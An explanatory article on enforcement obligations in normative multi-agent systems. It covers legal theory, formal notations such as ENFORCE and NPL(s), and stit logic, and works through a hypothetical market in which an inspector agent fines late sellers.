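# Enforcement obligations: norms that require one agent to enforce the norms of another

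## What is an enforcement obligation?

An enforcement obligation is a norm that requires one agent to enforce a norm that applies to another. Referees, tax auditors, building inspectors and some computer programs have such obligations. The field that mainly studies them is normative multi-agent systems, a branch of computer science that uses ideas from law, logic and sociology to regulate groups of programs that act with some independence from each other.

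In a hypothetical market, programs buy and sell on behalf of their owners. A seller that has received payment must deliver within three rounds of trading. An inspector must check deliveries and fine any seller that is late. The inspector's rule is an enforcement obligation because it requires the inspector to act when another agent breaks a rule.

Each program in the market is an agent, something that acts on its surroundings to achieve its goals. Interacting agents form a multi-agent system. A norm is an obligation, prohibition or permission that applies to stated agents in stated circumstances, and its addressee is the agent whose behaviour it governs. The seller is the addressee of the delivery norm, and the inspector is the addressee of the enforcement obligation, which makes it an enforcer. The delivery norm is the primary norm, the one to be enforced. A seller that takes the money and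 lets three rounds pass without delivering violates it, and the fine is a sanction, a consequence of the violation. Yan, Nardin and colleagues (2024), in *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions*, also count rewards as sanctions, so a lower market fee for prompt sellers would be one too.

The inspector's duty has two parts. A check norm requires it to look for late deliveries, and a reaction norm requires it to fine any late sellers it finds. An inspector that never looks has broken the check norm even if every seller was on time, while one that sees a late delivery but doesn't fine the seller has broken the reaction norm.

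This matters mainly because not every seller can be relied on to deliver. The market is an open system, so agents built by other people may enter it. *A Normative Framework for Agent-Based Systems*, by López y López, Luck and d'Inverno, is designed for such agents, which act for different users and decide in the light of their own goals whether to comply with a norm. *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems*, by Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2006), includes the freedom to disobey in its definition of the field. It treats norms as soft constraints and requires a system that uses them to have a way of dealing with agents that break them.

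### Duties, powers and rules that look similar

Suppose the market's rules also required a late seller to compensate the buyer. Lateness would trigger this duty too, but the duty would fall on the violator, so it would not be an enforcement obligation. López y López and colleagues give a similar example of an airline that must find its passengers somewhere to stay when their plane cannot take off. They also describe a university where students must pay for their rooms and a further norm specifies what the hall manager must do about a student who refuses. The hall manager does have an enforcement obligation. A compensation rule still needs enforcers, since a seller that ignored the deadline can also ignore the debt. Boella and colleagues argue similarly that a contract clause requiring the violator to pay a penalty still needs someone, such as police agents, to notice the breach and collect.

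A permission to punish is weaker than an obligation to punish. If the rules only permit the inspector to fine late sellers, an inspector that never fines anyone has not violated them. An obligation to punish does imply a permission to punish, at least in standard deontic logic (the logic of obligation and permission).

A power is different again, because it determines whether a fine is valid. The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, in *The Variety of Laws*, a chapter of his book *The Concept of Law* (1961), took an example from the County Courts Act of 1959, which let county courts hear actions for the recovery of land with an annual value of up to £100. A judge who made an order about more valuable land committed no offence, but the order was defective and a higher court could quash it. Hart noted that rules forbidding a judge to do something under penalty would be additional to the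 rules that give the judge jurisdiction. By the same reasoning, an inspector can have the power to issue valid fines without a duty to issue any, or have the duty without the power, in which case nobody has to pay the fines.

López y López and colleagues combine the duty and the entitlement in a single norm. In their framework, only the addressees of enforcement and reward norms may punish or reward. They restrict this because, if anyone could punish, several agents might punish one offender for the same offence, selfish agents might demand unjust punishments, and offenders might refuse to accept any. An inspector can still go wrong by fining a seller that was on time or by failing to fine one that was late, and a rule that restricts who may fine addresses only the first error.

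Some norms govern the making of other norms. For example, the market might let a committee of traders change the delivery deadline from three rounds to five. The philosopher G. H. von Wright, in *Norms of Higher Order*, a chapter of *Norm and Action* (1963), reserved the term "higher order" for norms about issuing or cancelling other norms. In his example, city magistrates are permitted to set speed limits and parking rules, and a superior authority may also order them to do so. King (2016), in *Governing Governance*, built a formal framework for such constraints on a larger scale, where human rights charters and European directives influence which laws a national government should enact, and its own procedures determine how and when it can enact them.

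The inspector has no say over the deadline and enforces whatever deadline there is. The distinction between enforcement obligations and higher-order norms is less clear if fining a seller consists in ordering it to pay. Even an order to a single seller is a prescription in von Wright's sense, so a duty to give that order would be a higher-order norm. It would still be an enforcement obligation, because the inspector must give the order on the ground that the seller broke a rule already in force.

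### The idea in legal theory

Legal theorists studied duties to punish long before anyone wrote them into software. The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen, in *General Theory of Law and State* (1945), put them at the centre of law. He observed that law, morality and religion all forbid murder, but morality only forbids it. Law also provides that if one man commits murder, "another man, designated by the legal order", shall apply a prescribed measure of coercion to him. An official who takes away a thief's liberty or property by force does what the law forbids everybody else to do, so the legal order has to settle who may use force and under what conditions. For Kelsen, a rule against theft binds the judge as well as the would-be thief, and it still binds the judge even if the thief escapes punishment.

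Pressed to its limit, this makes every law a direction to officials: if anyone does X, apply sanction Y. *Kelsen's View of the Addressee of the Law* attributes to him the position that citizens are at most secondary addressees of the law, and the same commentary finds some support for him in the wording of modern codes, whose verbs are in the indicative and not the imperative. (Kelsen's own vocabulary can mislead here. His "primary norm" is the one that stipulates the sanction, whereas in work on multi-agent systems the primary norm is the one that the enforcer enforces.)

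In *Directives and Norms*, the philosopher of law Alf Ross (1968) asked what it means for a norm to exist. The sociologist Theodor Geiger had answered that a norm of the form "in situation *s*, do *b*" exists in a society if, in most cases, people in *s* either do *b* or are sanctioned by others when they do not. Ross objected that this reduces a norm to a regularity of behaviour, which people cannot follow or feel bound by as they can a norm. He defined a norm as a directive, a meaning that presents a pattern of conduct, which corresponds to social facts. These facts are that people mostly follow the pattern and do so in the belief that it binds them. For legal norms, he looked to the conduct and beliefs of judges. He held that legal rules are logically directives to the courts on how to decide cases, even if citizens experience their own duties as rules in their own right. López y López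 and colleagues draw on Ross in their account of enforcement norms, which specify who must apply a punishment and in which circumstances.

Hart thought that theories of this type hide most of what law does. People usually learn the rules, see that the rules apply to them and conform without any official getting involved. Officials' duties, though indispensable, are provisions for when that process fails. He pointed out that the law can direct officials to take the same sum from the same person as a fine or as a tax, but it is a fine only because the person broke a rule meant to guide conduct. A theory addressed to officials might tell a "bad man" all he wants to know, which is what will happen to him, but it neglects the "puzzled man" who would do what the law requires if someone told him what it was. Hart compared such a theory to one of cricket on which all the rules are instructions to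 the umpire and the scorer, so that scoring a run is merely an occasion for the scorer to write something in a book.

Kelsen's remarks about theft are milder than the version Hart attacked, since in them the rule also binds ordinary people. Hart's objection still applies to the market with little change. If a designer deletes the delivery norm and keeps only an instruction to the inspector to charge sellers that take longer than three rounds, the same money changes hands. But sellers may now deliver late and pay the charge, and a seller designed to follow the rules has no rule requiring it to deliver on time. A designer who wants sellers to treat the deadline as binding has to write both norms. In criminal law the corresponding norms are called the conduct norm and the sanction norm, and Mañalich, in *Reglas primarias de obligación*, finds in Hart a distinction between them based on their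 functions.

### Regimentation and enforcement

A designer can sometimes do without the inspector by making violations impossible, which is called regimentation. For example, the market's software could take custody of the goods before it accepts the buyer's money, then hand over both at once, so that no seller could be paid and still deliver late. Enforcement leaves the violation possible and attaches a response to it. Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre, in *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, treat the choice between the two as part of the general problem of how to ensure that agents comply with the norms a system's designer has specified.

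A designer can also build regimentation into the agents, so that a seller, for example, would not choose to be late. Yan and colleagues describe several such designs. In one, called NoA, the agent discards any possible action that would violate a norm it has adopted. In another, the Normative AgentSpeak(L) architecture, the agent rewrites its plan library by adding plans for new obligations and suppressing plans that contain forbidden actions.

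Both methods have limits. The designer of an open market cannot install filters in programs that outsiders wrote. Holding the goods in advance works for a finished file, but not for a translation that the seller starts only after being paid. Regimentation also removes choices that an agent may need. López y López and colleagues remark that violating a norm is sometimes justified, for example when an agent can comply with only one of two conflicting norms. Under enforcement, the rules can allow for such cases after the violation.

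In a sample program by Yan and colleagues, an agent named alice has three seconds to achieve a goal. If she misses the deadline and is not in an emergency, a fine is due. Another norm requires a second agent, bob, to apply the fine within two seconds or face removal from the system. Bob's duty is the enforcement obligation. The program specifies separately that a fine is due and that a particular agent must impose it, whereas everyday talk of "a rule with a penalty" doesn't distinguish the two.

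### Who controls the enforcer

The designer of a market that relies on enforcement may or may not control the agents that do the enforcing. The designer controls an agent by setting its program, training or goals. An internal enforcer is a controlled agent whose goals include enforcement. An external enforcer is one that the designer does not control, and it may neglect or abuse its duty.

An enforcer is "internal" or "external" depending on who controls it, not on whether it polices itself. A seller that holds itself to the three-round deadline is not an internal enforcer, however strict it is. An inspector that the market's designer wrote is an internal enforcer, even if it polices only strangers' programs. This distinction is separate from a more familiar classification by Yan and colleagues, in which the enforcer may be a single authority (the institutional approach), a subset of agents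 equipped to police others (the social approach), or only the agents themselves (self-enforcement). Police agents under the social approach can be internal or external, depending on who set their goals.

Davidsson and Johansson, in a paper that Boella and colleagues summarise, concluded that a more open artificial society has to rely more on the owners and designers of the individual agents for compliance with its norms. In a more closed society, the environment's designer or owner may control the degree of compliance.

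The designer of an open market that needs an inspector can therefore program or train one whose goals include checking deliveries and fining late sellers. Or the designer can place the enforcement obligation on an outside agent, such as another trader or a program that an auditing firm runs. The designer must then find a way to get that agent to comply, which may require further norms and enforcers.

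## How is a duty to enforce written down?

A designer who wants a program to act on the inspector's duty has to write that duty in a notation that programs can process. In 2004 Vázquez-Salceda, Aldewereld and Dignum, in *Norms in Multiagent Systems*, proposed one in which it fits on a single line. They write an ordinary norm as N(a, S IF C). N is one of the words OBLIGED, PERMITTED and FORBIDDEN, *a* is the addressee, S is an action or a state of affairs, with or without a deadline, and C is an optional condition. For an enforcement obligation, they put a whole norm of this kind inside an operator, ENFORCE:

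```
OBLIGED(a ENFORCE(N(a, S IF C)))
```

Their example is OBLIGED(ONT ENFORCE(FORBIDDEN(person DO sell(organ)))), which means that ONT, the Spanish national transplant organisation, must enforce the ban on selling organs. As the example shows, the letter *a* can stand for a different agent in each place. The market inspector's duty would look like this:

```
OBLIGED(inspector ENFORCE(OBLIGED((seller DO deliver(goods))
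        BEFORE (time(done(payment)) + 3 rounds))))
```

The outer word is always OBLIGED, so a designer cannot use this form to permit enforcement without requiring it. The inner norm cannot contain another ENFORCE, so a designer cannot write that someone must enforce the inspector's duty. The form also has no place for a deadline on the enforcement itself. The inner norm can be a permission. One example permits an administrator to enter data about suspects in a criminal register, and the data-entry form alerts an enforcer when a user submits such data. Enforcing that permission presumably means stopping users who don't have it, since nobody breaks a rule by leaving a permission unused.

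The meaning of ENFORCE itself is less clear. It could require ONT to ensure that nobody sells an organ, or to respond when somebody does. Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues give the notation no formal semantics in the paper, but their advice to programmers fits the second reading. An implementation has to detect that a norm is in force, detect violations of it, and then deal with them.

### A norm triggered by a violation

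López y López and colleagues give an enforcement obligation the same parts as any other norm, with no special operator. It counts as an enforcement obligation because of its relation to a second norm. They use Z, a specification language based on set theory and first-order logic. They describe the world by its attributes, the features that an agent can perceive. A state of the environment is a set of attributes, and so is a goal, which is a situation that an agent wants to bring about.

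A norm has seven parts. Its normative goals are the states that its addressees must bring about or, under a prohibition, avoid. The beneficiaries are the agents that gain if the addressees succeed, and an addressee may consider them when deciding whether to comply. The context is the situation in which the norm applies. The exceptions are situations in which nobody may punish an addressee for failing to comply. The rewards and punishments are also goals, but other agents must achieve them. Every norm needs at least one goal, at least one addressee and a context. The context and the exceptions must not overlap, and nothing can be both a reward and a punishment.

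The market needs three such norms:

| Part | Delivery norm | Fining norm | Rebate norm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normative goals | The buyer has the goods within three rounds of paying | The seller has paid a fine of 20 | The seller's next market fee is half the usual one |
| Addressees | Sellers | The inspector | The inspector |
| Beneficiaries | Buyers | Buyers | Sellers |
| Context | The buyer has paid | Three rounds have passed since the buyer paid, and the goods have not arrived | The goods arrived within three rounds |
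| Exceptions | The delivery server is down | The server was down when the goods were due | The seller has left the market |
| Rewards | The seller's next market fee is half the usual one | None | None |
| Punishments | The seller has paid a fine of 20 | None | None |

The framework has no separate place for a deadline, so the three rounds are part of the delivery norm's goal.

Two norms are interlocking if complying with or violating one triggers the other. For example, employees trigger their employer's duty to pay them by doing their work. López y López and colleagues give each addressee its own copy, or "instance", of a norm and judge fulfilment separately for each, so one late seller among a hundred is enough to trigger the fining norm.

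An enforcement norm is an interlocking norm that meets a further condition:

```
enforces(n1, n2)  ⇔  lockedbynoncompliance(n2, n1)
                     ∧ n2.punishments ⊆ n1.normativegoals
```

The first line requires the context of n1 to be a situation in which some addressee has violated n2. The second requires every punishment listed in n2 to be among the goals of n1. Let n1 be the fining norm and n2 the delivery norm. A seller that takes the money and lets three rounds pass without delivering has violated the delivery norm, which puts the market in the fining norm's context. The delivery norm's only punishment is that the seller has paid a fine of 20, which is also the fining norm's goal. The fining norm therefore enforces the delivery norm.

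The definition of a reward norm has the same form, with compliance in place of violation:

```
rewardnorm(n1, n2)  ⇔  lockedbycompliance(n2, n1)
                       ∧ n2.rewards ⊆ n1.normativegoals
```

A punctual delivery triggers the rebate norm, whose goal is the reward that the delivery norm lists.

These definitions link the seller's punishments to the inspector's duties. If a designer raised the fine to 30 in the delivery norm but forgot to change the fining norm, the second condition would fail, and a program could find the mistake by comparing the two sets. Because goals are states and not actions, the inspector can choose how to get the seller to pay, perhaps by deducting the money from its account. The inspector's goals must include every listed punishment, but they may also include others, such as a refund for the buyer. If the delivery norm listed both a fine and a suspension,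 and two separate norms assigned the fine to the inspector and the suspension to a registrar, neither would count as enforcing the delivery norm, since neither would include every punishment.

In other cases the definition is too broad. If the delivery norm listed no punishments, the second condition would hold automatically, because the empty set is a subset of every set. Any duty triggered by lateness would then be an enforcement norm, even the late seller's own duty to compensate the buyer. The fining norm also has to repeat any exceptions to the delivery norm, because López y López and colleagues assess fulfilment through the normative goals. A seller that was late because the server was down has still not fulfilled the delivery norm, so without the exception the inspector would have to punish that seller.

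Every enforcement norm must have a norm to enforce, but a norm can exist without another norm to enforce it. If the designer deleted the fining norm, the delivery norm would still apply and would still list a fine, but nobody in the market would be entitled to collect it. The framework allows a norm to have several addressees and allows several norms to enforce the same one, so to rule out double punishment, the designer must write only one fining norm and address it only to the inspector. Addressees have to be members of the system, so an auditing firm's program would have to join the market and adopt at least some of its norms before it could serve as inspector. The designer can also apply the definition again to write a norm that enforces the fining norm, and has to decide when to stop adding such norms.

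### Punishments that may never come

López y López and colleagues describe one strategy, called "pressured", in which an agent obeys a norm only under threat of punishment. If complying would not interfere with any of its goals, the agent complies as long as the punishment would interfere with at least one. If complying would interfere with some of its goals, the agent complies only if the goals it would lose through punishment are more important. For example, a seller would deliver on time if putting off other orders to do so meant losing goals with an importance of 5, but the fine meant losing goals with an importance of 8.

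This comparison leaves out the chance that the fine never comes. To keep their model simple, López y López and colleagues assume that enforcers always punish and always reward, though they acknowledge that this may not happen. The assumption also means that an agent that decides to violate a norm immediately drops the goals that the punishment would hinder. A seller that had planned to spend its last 20 on advertising would give up the plan as soon as it decided to deliver late, even if nobody ever fined it.

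But the inspector is also an autonomous agent, and the framework allows for the possibility that it disobeys. The fining norm lists no punishment for an inspector that ignores it, so an inspector that followed the pressured strategy would have no reason to obey it and would fine nobody, even if fining took no effort. The sellers would still deliver on time for fear of fines, because their reasoning does not account for an inspector that disobeys.

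Some other models include a probability at this point. López y López and colleagues cite work by Boella and Lesmo in which an agent considers how likely an enforcer is to catch it, but they regard such proposals as too specific to cover the different ways agents respond to norms. Yan and colleagues describe a model by Fagundes and colleagues in which self-interested agents consider what they would lose by violating a norm and how likely they are to be detected.

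A seller deciding whether to deliver late needs to know how likely it is to be fined, which depends on how often the inspector notices late deliveries and how often it then imposes the fine. Suppose the inspector notices four late deliveries in five. If it fines every late seller it notices, the seller's expected loss from the fine is 0.8 × 8 = 6.4, more than the 5 it would lose by being punctual. If it fines only half of them, the expected loss falls to 3.2, and the seller does better to deliver late.

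### Looking for violations and reacting to them

In *Ubi Lex, Ibi Poena*, Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum illustrate the division between check norms and reaction norms with an example based on Spanish data protection policies for organ allocation. The primary norm, which they call "substantive", forbids the National Transplant Organization to use racial data when it allocates organs. The check norm requires an inspecting authority to make random checks every two months. Under the reaction norm, the hospital must be fined if racial data played a part in the allocation.

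The example is only a sketch. The check norm has an addressee, but the reaction norm does not specify who must impose the fine, so it would not count as a norm in the framework of López y López and colleagues. The fine also falls on the hospital, although the prohibition applies to the transplant organisation.

The check norm adds a duty to monitor, which the earlier definition of enforcement lacks. López y López and colleagues write that an enforcer's main responsibility is to monitor compliance, but their formal definition covers only the punishment. A check norm could not satisfy that definition when the primary norm lists a fine, because checking a delivery doesn't fine anybody. Nor does a violation trigger the duty to check, since the inspector has to check punctual deliveries as well as late ones. The omission matters because agents in their framework act only on norms whose context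 they believe to hold. An inspector that never checks deliveries never comes to believe that a seller is late, so it never has to decide whether to obey the fining norm.

Even with both norms in place, the designer has to choose what triggers the reaction. If a late delivery triggers it, an inspector that checks carefully but misses one has violated the reaction norm. If the inspector's discovery of the lateness triggers it, an honest oversight is not a violation, but then only the check norm requires the inspector to look. In the transplant example, the use of the racial data triggers the reaction, whether or not anyone discovers that use.

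Grossi and colleagues distinguish direct checks from indirect ones. Direct checks include random inspections and constant monitoring, such as a referee watching a match. An indirect check starts with a complaint, which the enforcer then has to verify. They consider indirect checks more complex, since they require something like a tribunal within the institution, and leave them aside. Indirect checks would be a natural choice for the market, because buyers know whether their goods have arrived. But a buyer could lie to get a seller fined, so the inspector would need evidence besides the complaint.

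The checks a norm can reasonably demand depend on what the enforcer can find out and how much effort that takes. Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues classify norms on this basis. A system can easily check at any time whether a user has the access rights that an action requires. Deadlines are harder to check because an enforcer that tracked thousands of them second by second would have little capacity for anything else. Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues propose a clock, built into the agents' platform, that sends a signal when a deadline passes. They also propose a list of actions to watch, so that the platform alerts the enforcer when an agent starts or completes one of them. The enforcer then has to judge only whether that action was legal.

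If a check takes too long to run constantly, they suggest running it when the system is idle, at fixed intervals, or at random, the way airport staff check passengers. A system cannot tell by itself whether the personal data in a police register are correct, so it has to delegate that check to people or programs with other sources of information. A system can't observe some things at all, such as a secret message between two auctioneers, so the designer has to look for observable signs of them.

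The market would have norms of several of these kinds. The arrival of a file is easy to verify, particularly with a clock signal after three rounds. Judging the quality of a translation takes someone who reads both languages. If two sellers secretly agreed on a price, the inspector might notice only that their prices always moved together. The inspector could not reliably keep a check norm that required it to detect every such agreement.

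Reaction norms can require more than punishment. The chess referee described by Grossi and colleagues must signal an illegal move, suspend the game and order the player to take the move back. Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues separate the sanction from the repair, a plan for returning the system to an acceptable state. In their example, an allocator may not assign an organ to a patient without ensuring that the two are compatible. An alarm goes off when the allocator starts to assign an organ, and the enforcer checks whether the allocator has ensured compatibility. If it has not, the sanction is a report to the board. The repair is to halt the assignment, log the incident and let the assignment resume once the allocator has ensured compatibility.

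They attach these steps to the norm about organs, in a description that also states what counts as a violation and how to detect it. This procedure does not name an agent with a duty to carry it out, while the ENFORCE formula names the agent but omits the steps. A designer who used this notation for the inspector would need both the procedure and the formula.

### Duties that belong to a role

The market's operator may want to replace the inspecting program, or run three of them when trade is heavy, without rewriting the norms each time. Boella and van der Torre (2008), in *Substantive and procedural norms in normative multiagent systems*, study norms for agents that play a role in the normative system itself. They call these procedural norms, a notion from law, where such norms apply to legislators, lawyers and police officers. Procedural norms support the other norms, for example by motivating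 the agents in these roles to recognise violations or apply sanctions.

On this account, recognising a violation is an official act. Boella and van der Torre distinguish brute facts from institutional facts. It is a brute fact that a buyer's folder is still empty in the fourth round, and an institutional fact that the seller is in breach. A constitutive norm connects the two by providing that an empty folder after three rounds counts as late delivery. The system gives the task of applying this norm to particular cases to the agents that act on its behalf. Boella and van der Torre call this mechanism "delegation of power", because the system empowers the agents in its roles and also delegates some of its own goals to them.

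They formalise all three types of norm in input/output logic, where norms are rules that take facts as input and produce, for example, obligations as output. They use this formalisation to explain the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi's idea that the empowerment is mutual. The inspector can impose valid fines only because the market's norms give it that power, and the market can respond to late sellers only because some agent serves as inspector. So a procedural norm requires the inspector to use a power that other norms give it, whereas López y López and colleagues put the duty and the power in one norm.

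### Separating the sanction from the duty to apply it

Yan and colleagues wrote their example, in which bob must fine alice for missing a deadline, in the programming language NPL(s). It extends an earlier language, NPL, with explicit sanctions. An obligation in NPL(s) has the form obligation(a, m, g, d), where *a* is the addressee, *m* is a condition that must stay true for the obligation to remain active, *g* is the goal and *d* is the deadline. The obligation ends up fulfilled, unfulfilled or inactive, and the norm can call one or more sanction rules for each outcome. A sanction rule can have its own condition. If that condition holds, the rule produces a fact of the form sanction(a, s), which means that agent *a* has incurred sanction *s*.

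With one minute for each round of trading, the market's rules might look like this:

```
norm deliver: paid(Seller, Goods)
  -> obligation(Seller, not server_down, delivered(Seller, Goods), '3 minutes')
     if unfulfilled: late(Seller) .

sanction-rule late(Seller): not emergency(Seller)
  -> sanction(Seller, fine(20)) .

norm collect: sanction(Seller, fine(Amount))
  -> obligation(inspector, true, apply_fine(Seller, Amount), '1 minute') .
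```

The program contains two kinds of excuse. If the server fails, the seller's obligation becomes inactive and the seller hasn't violated anything. In an emergency, the seller still has to deliver and still violates the norm if it delivers late, but it isn't fined. The inspector also has a deadline. Neither the ENFORCE notation nor the framework of López y López and colleagues has a separate place for this deadline.

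The NPL(s) interpreter only determines which sanctions are due, so something else has to carry them out. Yan and colleagues mention that this could be an agent that reads the sanction fact and decides to act, or the environment, as when a driver who runs a red light is fined automatically. A further norm can also give the job to a particular agent, as in the last rule above. Earlier languages did not keep the sanction separate in this way. In NoA and the original NPL, a sanction is itself an obligation. In N-2APL, it is a change to the environment, specified as part of the norm.

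Yan and colleagues similarly suggest that the secondary norms in the framework of López y López and colleagues can be seen as sanctions. This is not quite right for enforcement norms, because the fine is a goal of a secondary norm addressed to the inspector, and the inspector has the duty even if it never fines anyone.

Once the two are separate, a fine can be due without anyone having a duty to collect it. In the example with alice and bob, alice incurs a fine of 20. Bob has a duty to collect only if a further fact supplies a number by which to multiply the fine. That number is 10 here, so he has to collect 200. Without that fact, alice would still incur the fine, but bob would not have to collect anything.

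Yan and colleagues also built an agent architecture around the language. It has two stores, based on an earlier model of sanctioning. The De Jure store holds the norms and sanction rules, and the De Facto store records which sanctions an agent decided on, which it carried out and how well they worked. The earlier model divides the work among five capabilities. A Detector detects actions that the norms regulate. An Evaluator determines whether they were violations and chooses sanctions using the history, and an Executor applies those sanctions. A Controller monitors whether the sanctions worked, and a Legislator revises the norms. Compared with the division into checking and reacting, this model adds a step between the two, deciding whether to impose a sanction and which one.

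They applied the architecture to a laboratory plant that fills bottles with products such as yogurt. One agent estimates how fast liquid flows through a valve, and another, which runs the filling station, can sanction it when a bottle contains too much or too little. As a sanction, the valve agent must adjust its estimate if the station agent's opinion of it has fallen below a threshold, and must start a cleaning procedure after three violations in a row. The agent that manages the plant can stop sending orders to a station after five violations in a row.

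The case study illustrates how the parts fit together, but Yan and colleagues leave testing the system in the real plant and evaluating the agents' performance to future work. For simplicity, they omit the Controller and the Legislator and assume that Executors always apply the sanction the Evaluator chose, though they note that an Executor might sometimes decide for itself. NPL(s) can express that bob failed to collect a fine, but no enforcer in the case study disobeys. Each agent also keeps the De Facto store among its own beliefs, so if an inspector decided on a fine and never collected it, the record of that failure would be stored in the inspector's own beliefs.

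## Can one agent be obliged to make another comply?

A duty to enforce the delivery deadline could require the inspector to guarantee that sellers deliver on time, to try to get them to do so, or to react when they do not. Suppose the inspector checks every sale, warns every slow seller and fines every late one, but one seller still delivers a round late. The inspector has then failed in a duty to guarantee punctual delivery, but has fulfilled a duty to try or to react. The ENFORCE notation does not specify which duty it means, so a designer who uses it has to choose one, based partly on which duties an inspector could fulfil.

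### Guaranteeing another agent's act

Stit logic (from "sees to it that") has an operator for what an agent's choice guarantees. *Alternative axiomatics and complexity of deliberative STIT theories* (Balbiani, Herzig and Troquard, 2007) describes its standard model, in which time is a tree of moments that branches towards the future. A history is one complete path through the tree. At each moment, an agent's possible choices divide the histories through that moment into groups. The agent's choice determines which group the actual history belongs to, but not which history within the group it is, because that also depends on what other agents do.

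A statement P is settled at a moment, written □P, if it is true on every history through that moment. In an example from *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* (2024), it is settled that today is Tuesday, since nobody's choice could make it another day. An agent *i* sees to it that P, written [i]P, if P is true on every history in the group that *i* chooses. Logicians call this operator the Chellas stit, after Brian Chellas. Oddly, it implies that every agent sees to it that today is Tuesday. The deliberative stit avoids this by also requiring that P is not settled.

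The model assumes that agents are independent, which means any combination of choices they could make at the same moment occurs on at least one history. One agent therefore cannot remove another's option by acting at the same moment.

Suppose that in the last round before the deadline, the seller either sends the goods or keeps them, and at the same moment the inspector either sends a warning or stays silent. Let P be "the goods arrive on time".

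| | Seller sends the goods | Seller keeps the goods |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Inspector warns** | P | not P |
| **Inspector stays silent** | P | not P |

Each cell is one history. The inspector chooses the row and the seller chooses the column. A seller that sends the goods sees to it that P, because P is true in the whole left column. For the inspector to see to it that the seller sees to it that P, the seller would have to see to it that P in both cells of the inspector's row, but in one of them the seller keeps the goods.

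No other way of filling in the table helps. If the seller sees to it that P in the top left cell, P must be true in both cells of the left column. If the seller also does so in the top right cell, P must be true in both cells of the right column. P is then true in all four cells, so it was settled whatever either agent chose. The general argument, for any two different agents *i* and *j* with any number of choices, has the same steps:

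```
1. Suppose [i][j]P is true on the actual history h.
2. Take any history h' through the same moment.
3. By independence, some history h'' combines i's choice on h
   with j's choice on h'.
4. h'' belongs to i's choice on h, so [j]P is true on h''.
5. h' belongs to j's choice on h'', so P is true on h'.
6. h' could be any history through the moment, so □P.
```

Conversely, if P is settled, every agent trivially sees to it that every other agent sees to it that P, so [i][j]P is equivalent to □P. Balbiani and colleagues use this equivalence to show that a stit logic with at least two agents does not need a separate operator for what is settled. With the deliberative stit, the nested statement is a contradiction, since P would have to be both settled and not settled.

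The inspector may still be able to guarantee delivery. If it had a spare copy of the file, it could send that to the buyer, and P would be true whatever the seller did. Whether the seller would then have complied depends on how the designer worded the delivery norm. In the framework of López y López and colleagues, norms set goals such as "the buyer has the goods", so a seller that did nothing would seem to have fulfilled its norm. If the norm instead required the seller to send the goods, the seller would have violated it.

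### Acting before the other agent chooses

The derivation covers choices made at the same moment, but enforcers often act earlier. *In the realm of agents* (Belnap and Perloff 1993) proves a similar impossibility for a version of stit in which the choice comes before the result it guarantees. One agent can, however, see to it that another does *not* do something. In the paper's example from *The Three Musketeers*, Count de Wardes kidnaps Madame Bonacieux to make her miss a rendezvous. The Count has to act first, because if they chose at the same moment, any choice that guaranteed her arrival would still be open to her and would succeed.

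The inspector could also act a round before the seller by taking custody of the goods and handing them over at the deadline, which is a form of regimentation. The goods would arrive on time, but the seller would not have delivered them in the deliberative sense, because it would have had no alternative. *A STIT Logic Analysis of Social Influence* (Lorini and Sartor, 2014) proves more generally that no agent can guarantee that another will deliberately see to something at the next moment. Suppose the inspector's choice in round two guaranteed that the seller would deliberately deliver in round three. Histories that differ only in what the seller does in round three have not yet separated in round two, so the inspector cannot choose between them. The seller would have to deliver on all of them, so the delivery would be settled before the seller chose and would not be deliberate.

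An earlier act can, however, change what the seller prefers to do. In an example of Lorini and Sartor, an apple, a banana and a pear are on a table, and the second of two agents likes apples best and pears least. If the first agent eats the apple, the second can still choose the pear, but a rational choice will be the banana. They define influence accordingly:

```
i influences j to bring about P  =
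    i sees to it that, at the next moment,
    if j's choice is rational, j deliberately sees to it that P
```

The influencer can add or remove options, as with the apple, or attach rewards and punishments to them. In the earlier example, the seller loses 5 by being punctual and 8 if it is fined. If the inspector publicly commits in round one to checking every delivery and fining every late seller, it influences this seller to be punctual. If the inspector commits to checking only half of the deliveries, the seller expects to lose only 4 by being late, so it does better to be late. The fine itself comes too late to influence the delivery it punishes, but it may influence later ones.

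The logic takes as given which choices are rational. Lorini and Sartor leave to future work how rationality depends on an agent's preferences over outcomes, so the comparison of 8, 5 and 4 takes place outside their logic. By "rational" they mean only that a choice fits the agent's own preferences, so the definition covers bribes and threats as well as lawful fines. It also allows the influenced agent to choose irrationally. For example, a seller with a faulty program might be late even when punishment is certain.

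Chellas thought it "bizarre" to deny that one agent can see to it that another sees to something. Belnap and Perloff accept this as a point about everyday language and look for other ways to formalise such sentences. When Queen Anne orders d'Artagnan to retrieve her diamond tags, she guarantees that he is obliged to retrieve them, but not that he will. Cardinal Richelieu guarantees only that Monsieur Bonacieux will either agree to spy on his wife or return to his cell. Similarly, an inspector that holds a deposit can see to it that the seller must either deliver or give up the deposit.

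Ingmar Pörn's logic of "bringing it about" is weaker than stit, and in it one agent can consistently bring it about that another brings something about. Lorini and Sartor defend stit's stricter result, arguing that an outcome can be attributed to an agent's action only if it might not have happened without that action. The dispute matters less for enforcement than it may seem. Pörn's logic allows that an inspector may sometimes bring about a seller's delivery, but a duty to guarantee delivery requires that the inspector always have an action available that is certain to work.

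### What the duty can demand

Many philosophers hold that "ought" implies "can", so nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do. *The Varieties of Ought-Implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (2026) combines stit with an operator for what ought to be the case for a particular agent. In such a language, one version of the principle is that if *i* ought to see to it that P, then *i* has a choice that guarantees P. The inspector has no choice that guarantees the seller's deliberate delivery, so on this version the inspector cannot have a duty to guarantee it. The paper attributes a weaker version to the logician Jaakko Hintikka, on which it ought to be the case that whatever is obligatory is possible. On this weaker version, impossible duties can exist, but they are defects in the rules.

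A rulebook can oblige one agent to make another comply. If the market's rules order the inspector to guarantee punctual delivery and fine it whenever a seller is late, the rule has an effect, but it works like an insurance contract. The inspector pays for other agents' lateness and can do nothing to avoid the fines, except perhaps keep doubtful sellers out.

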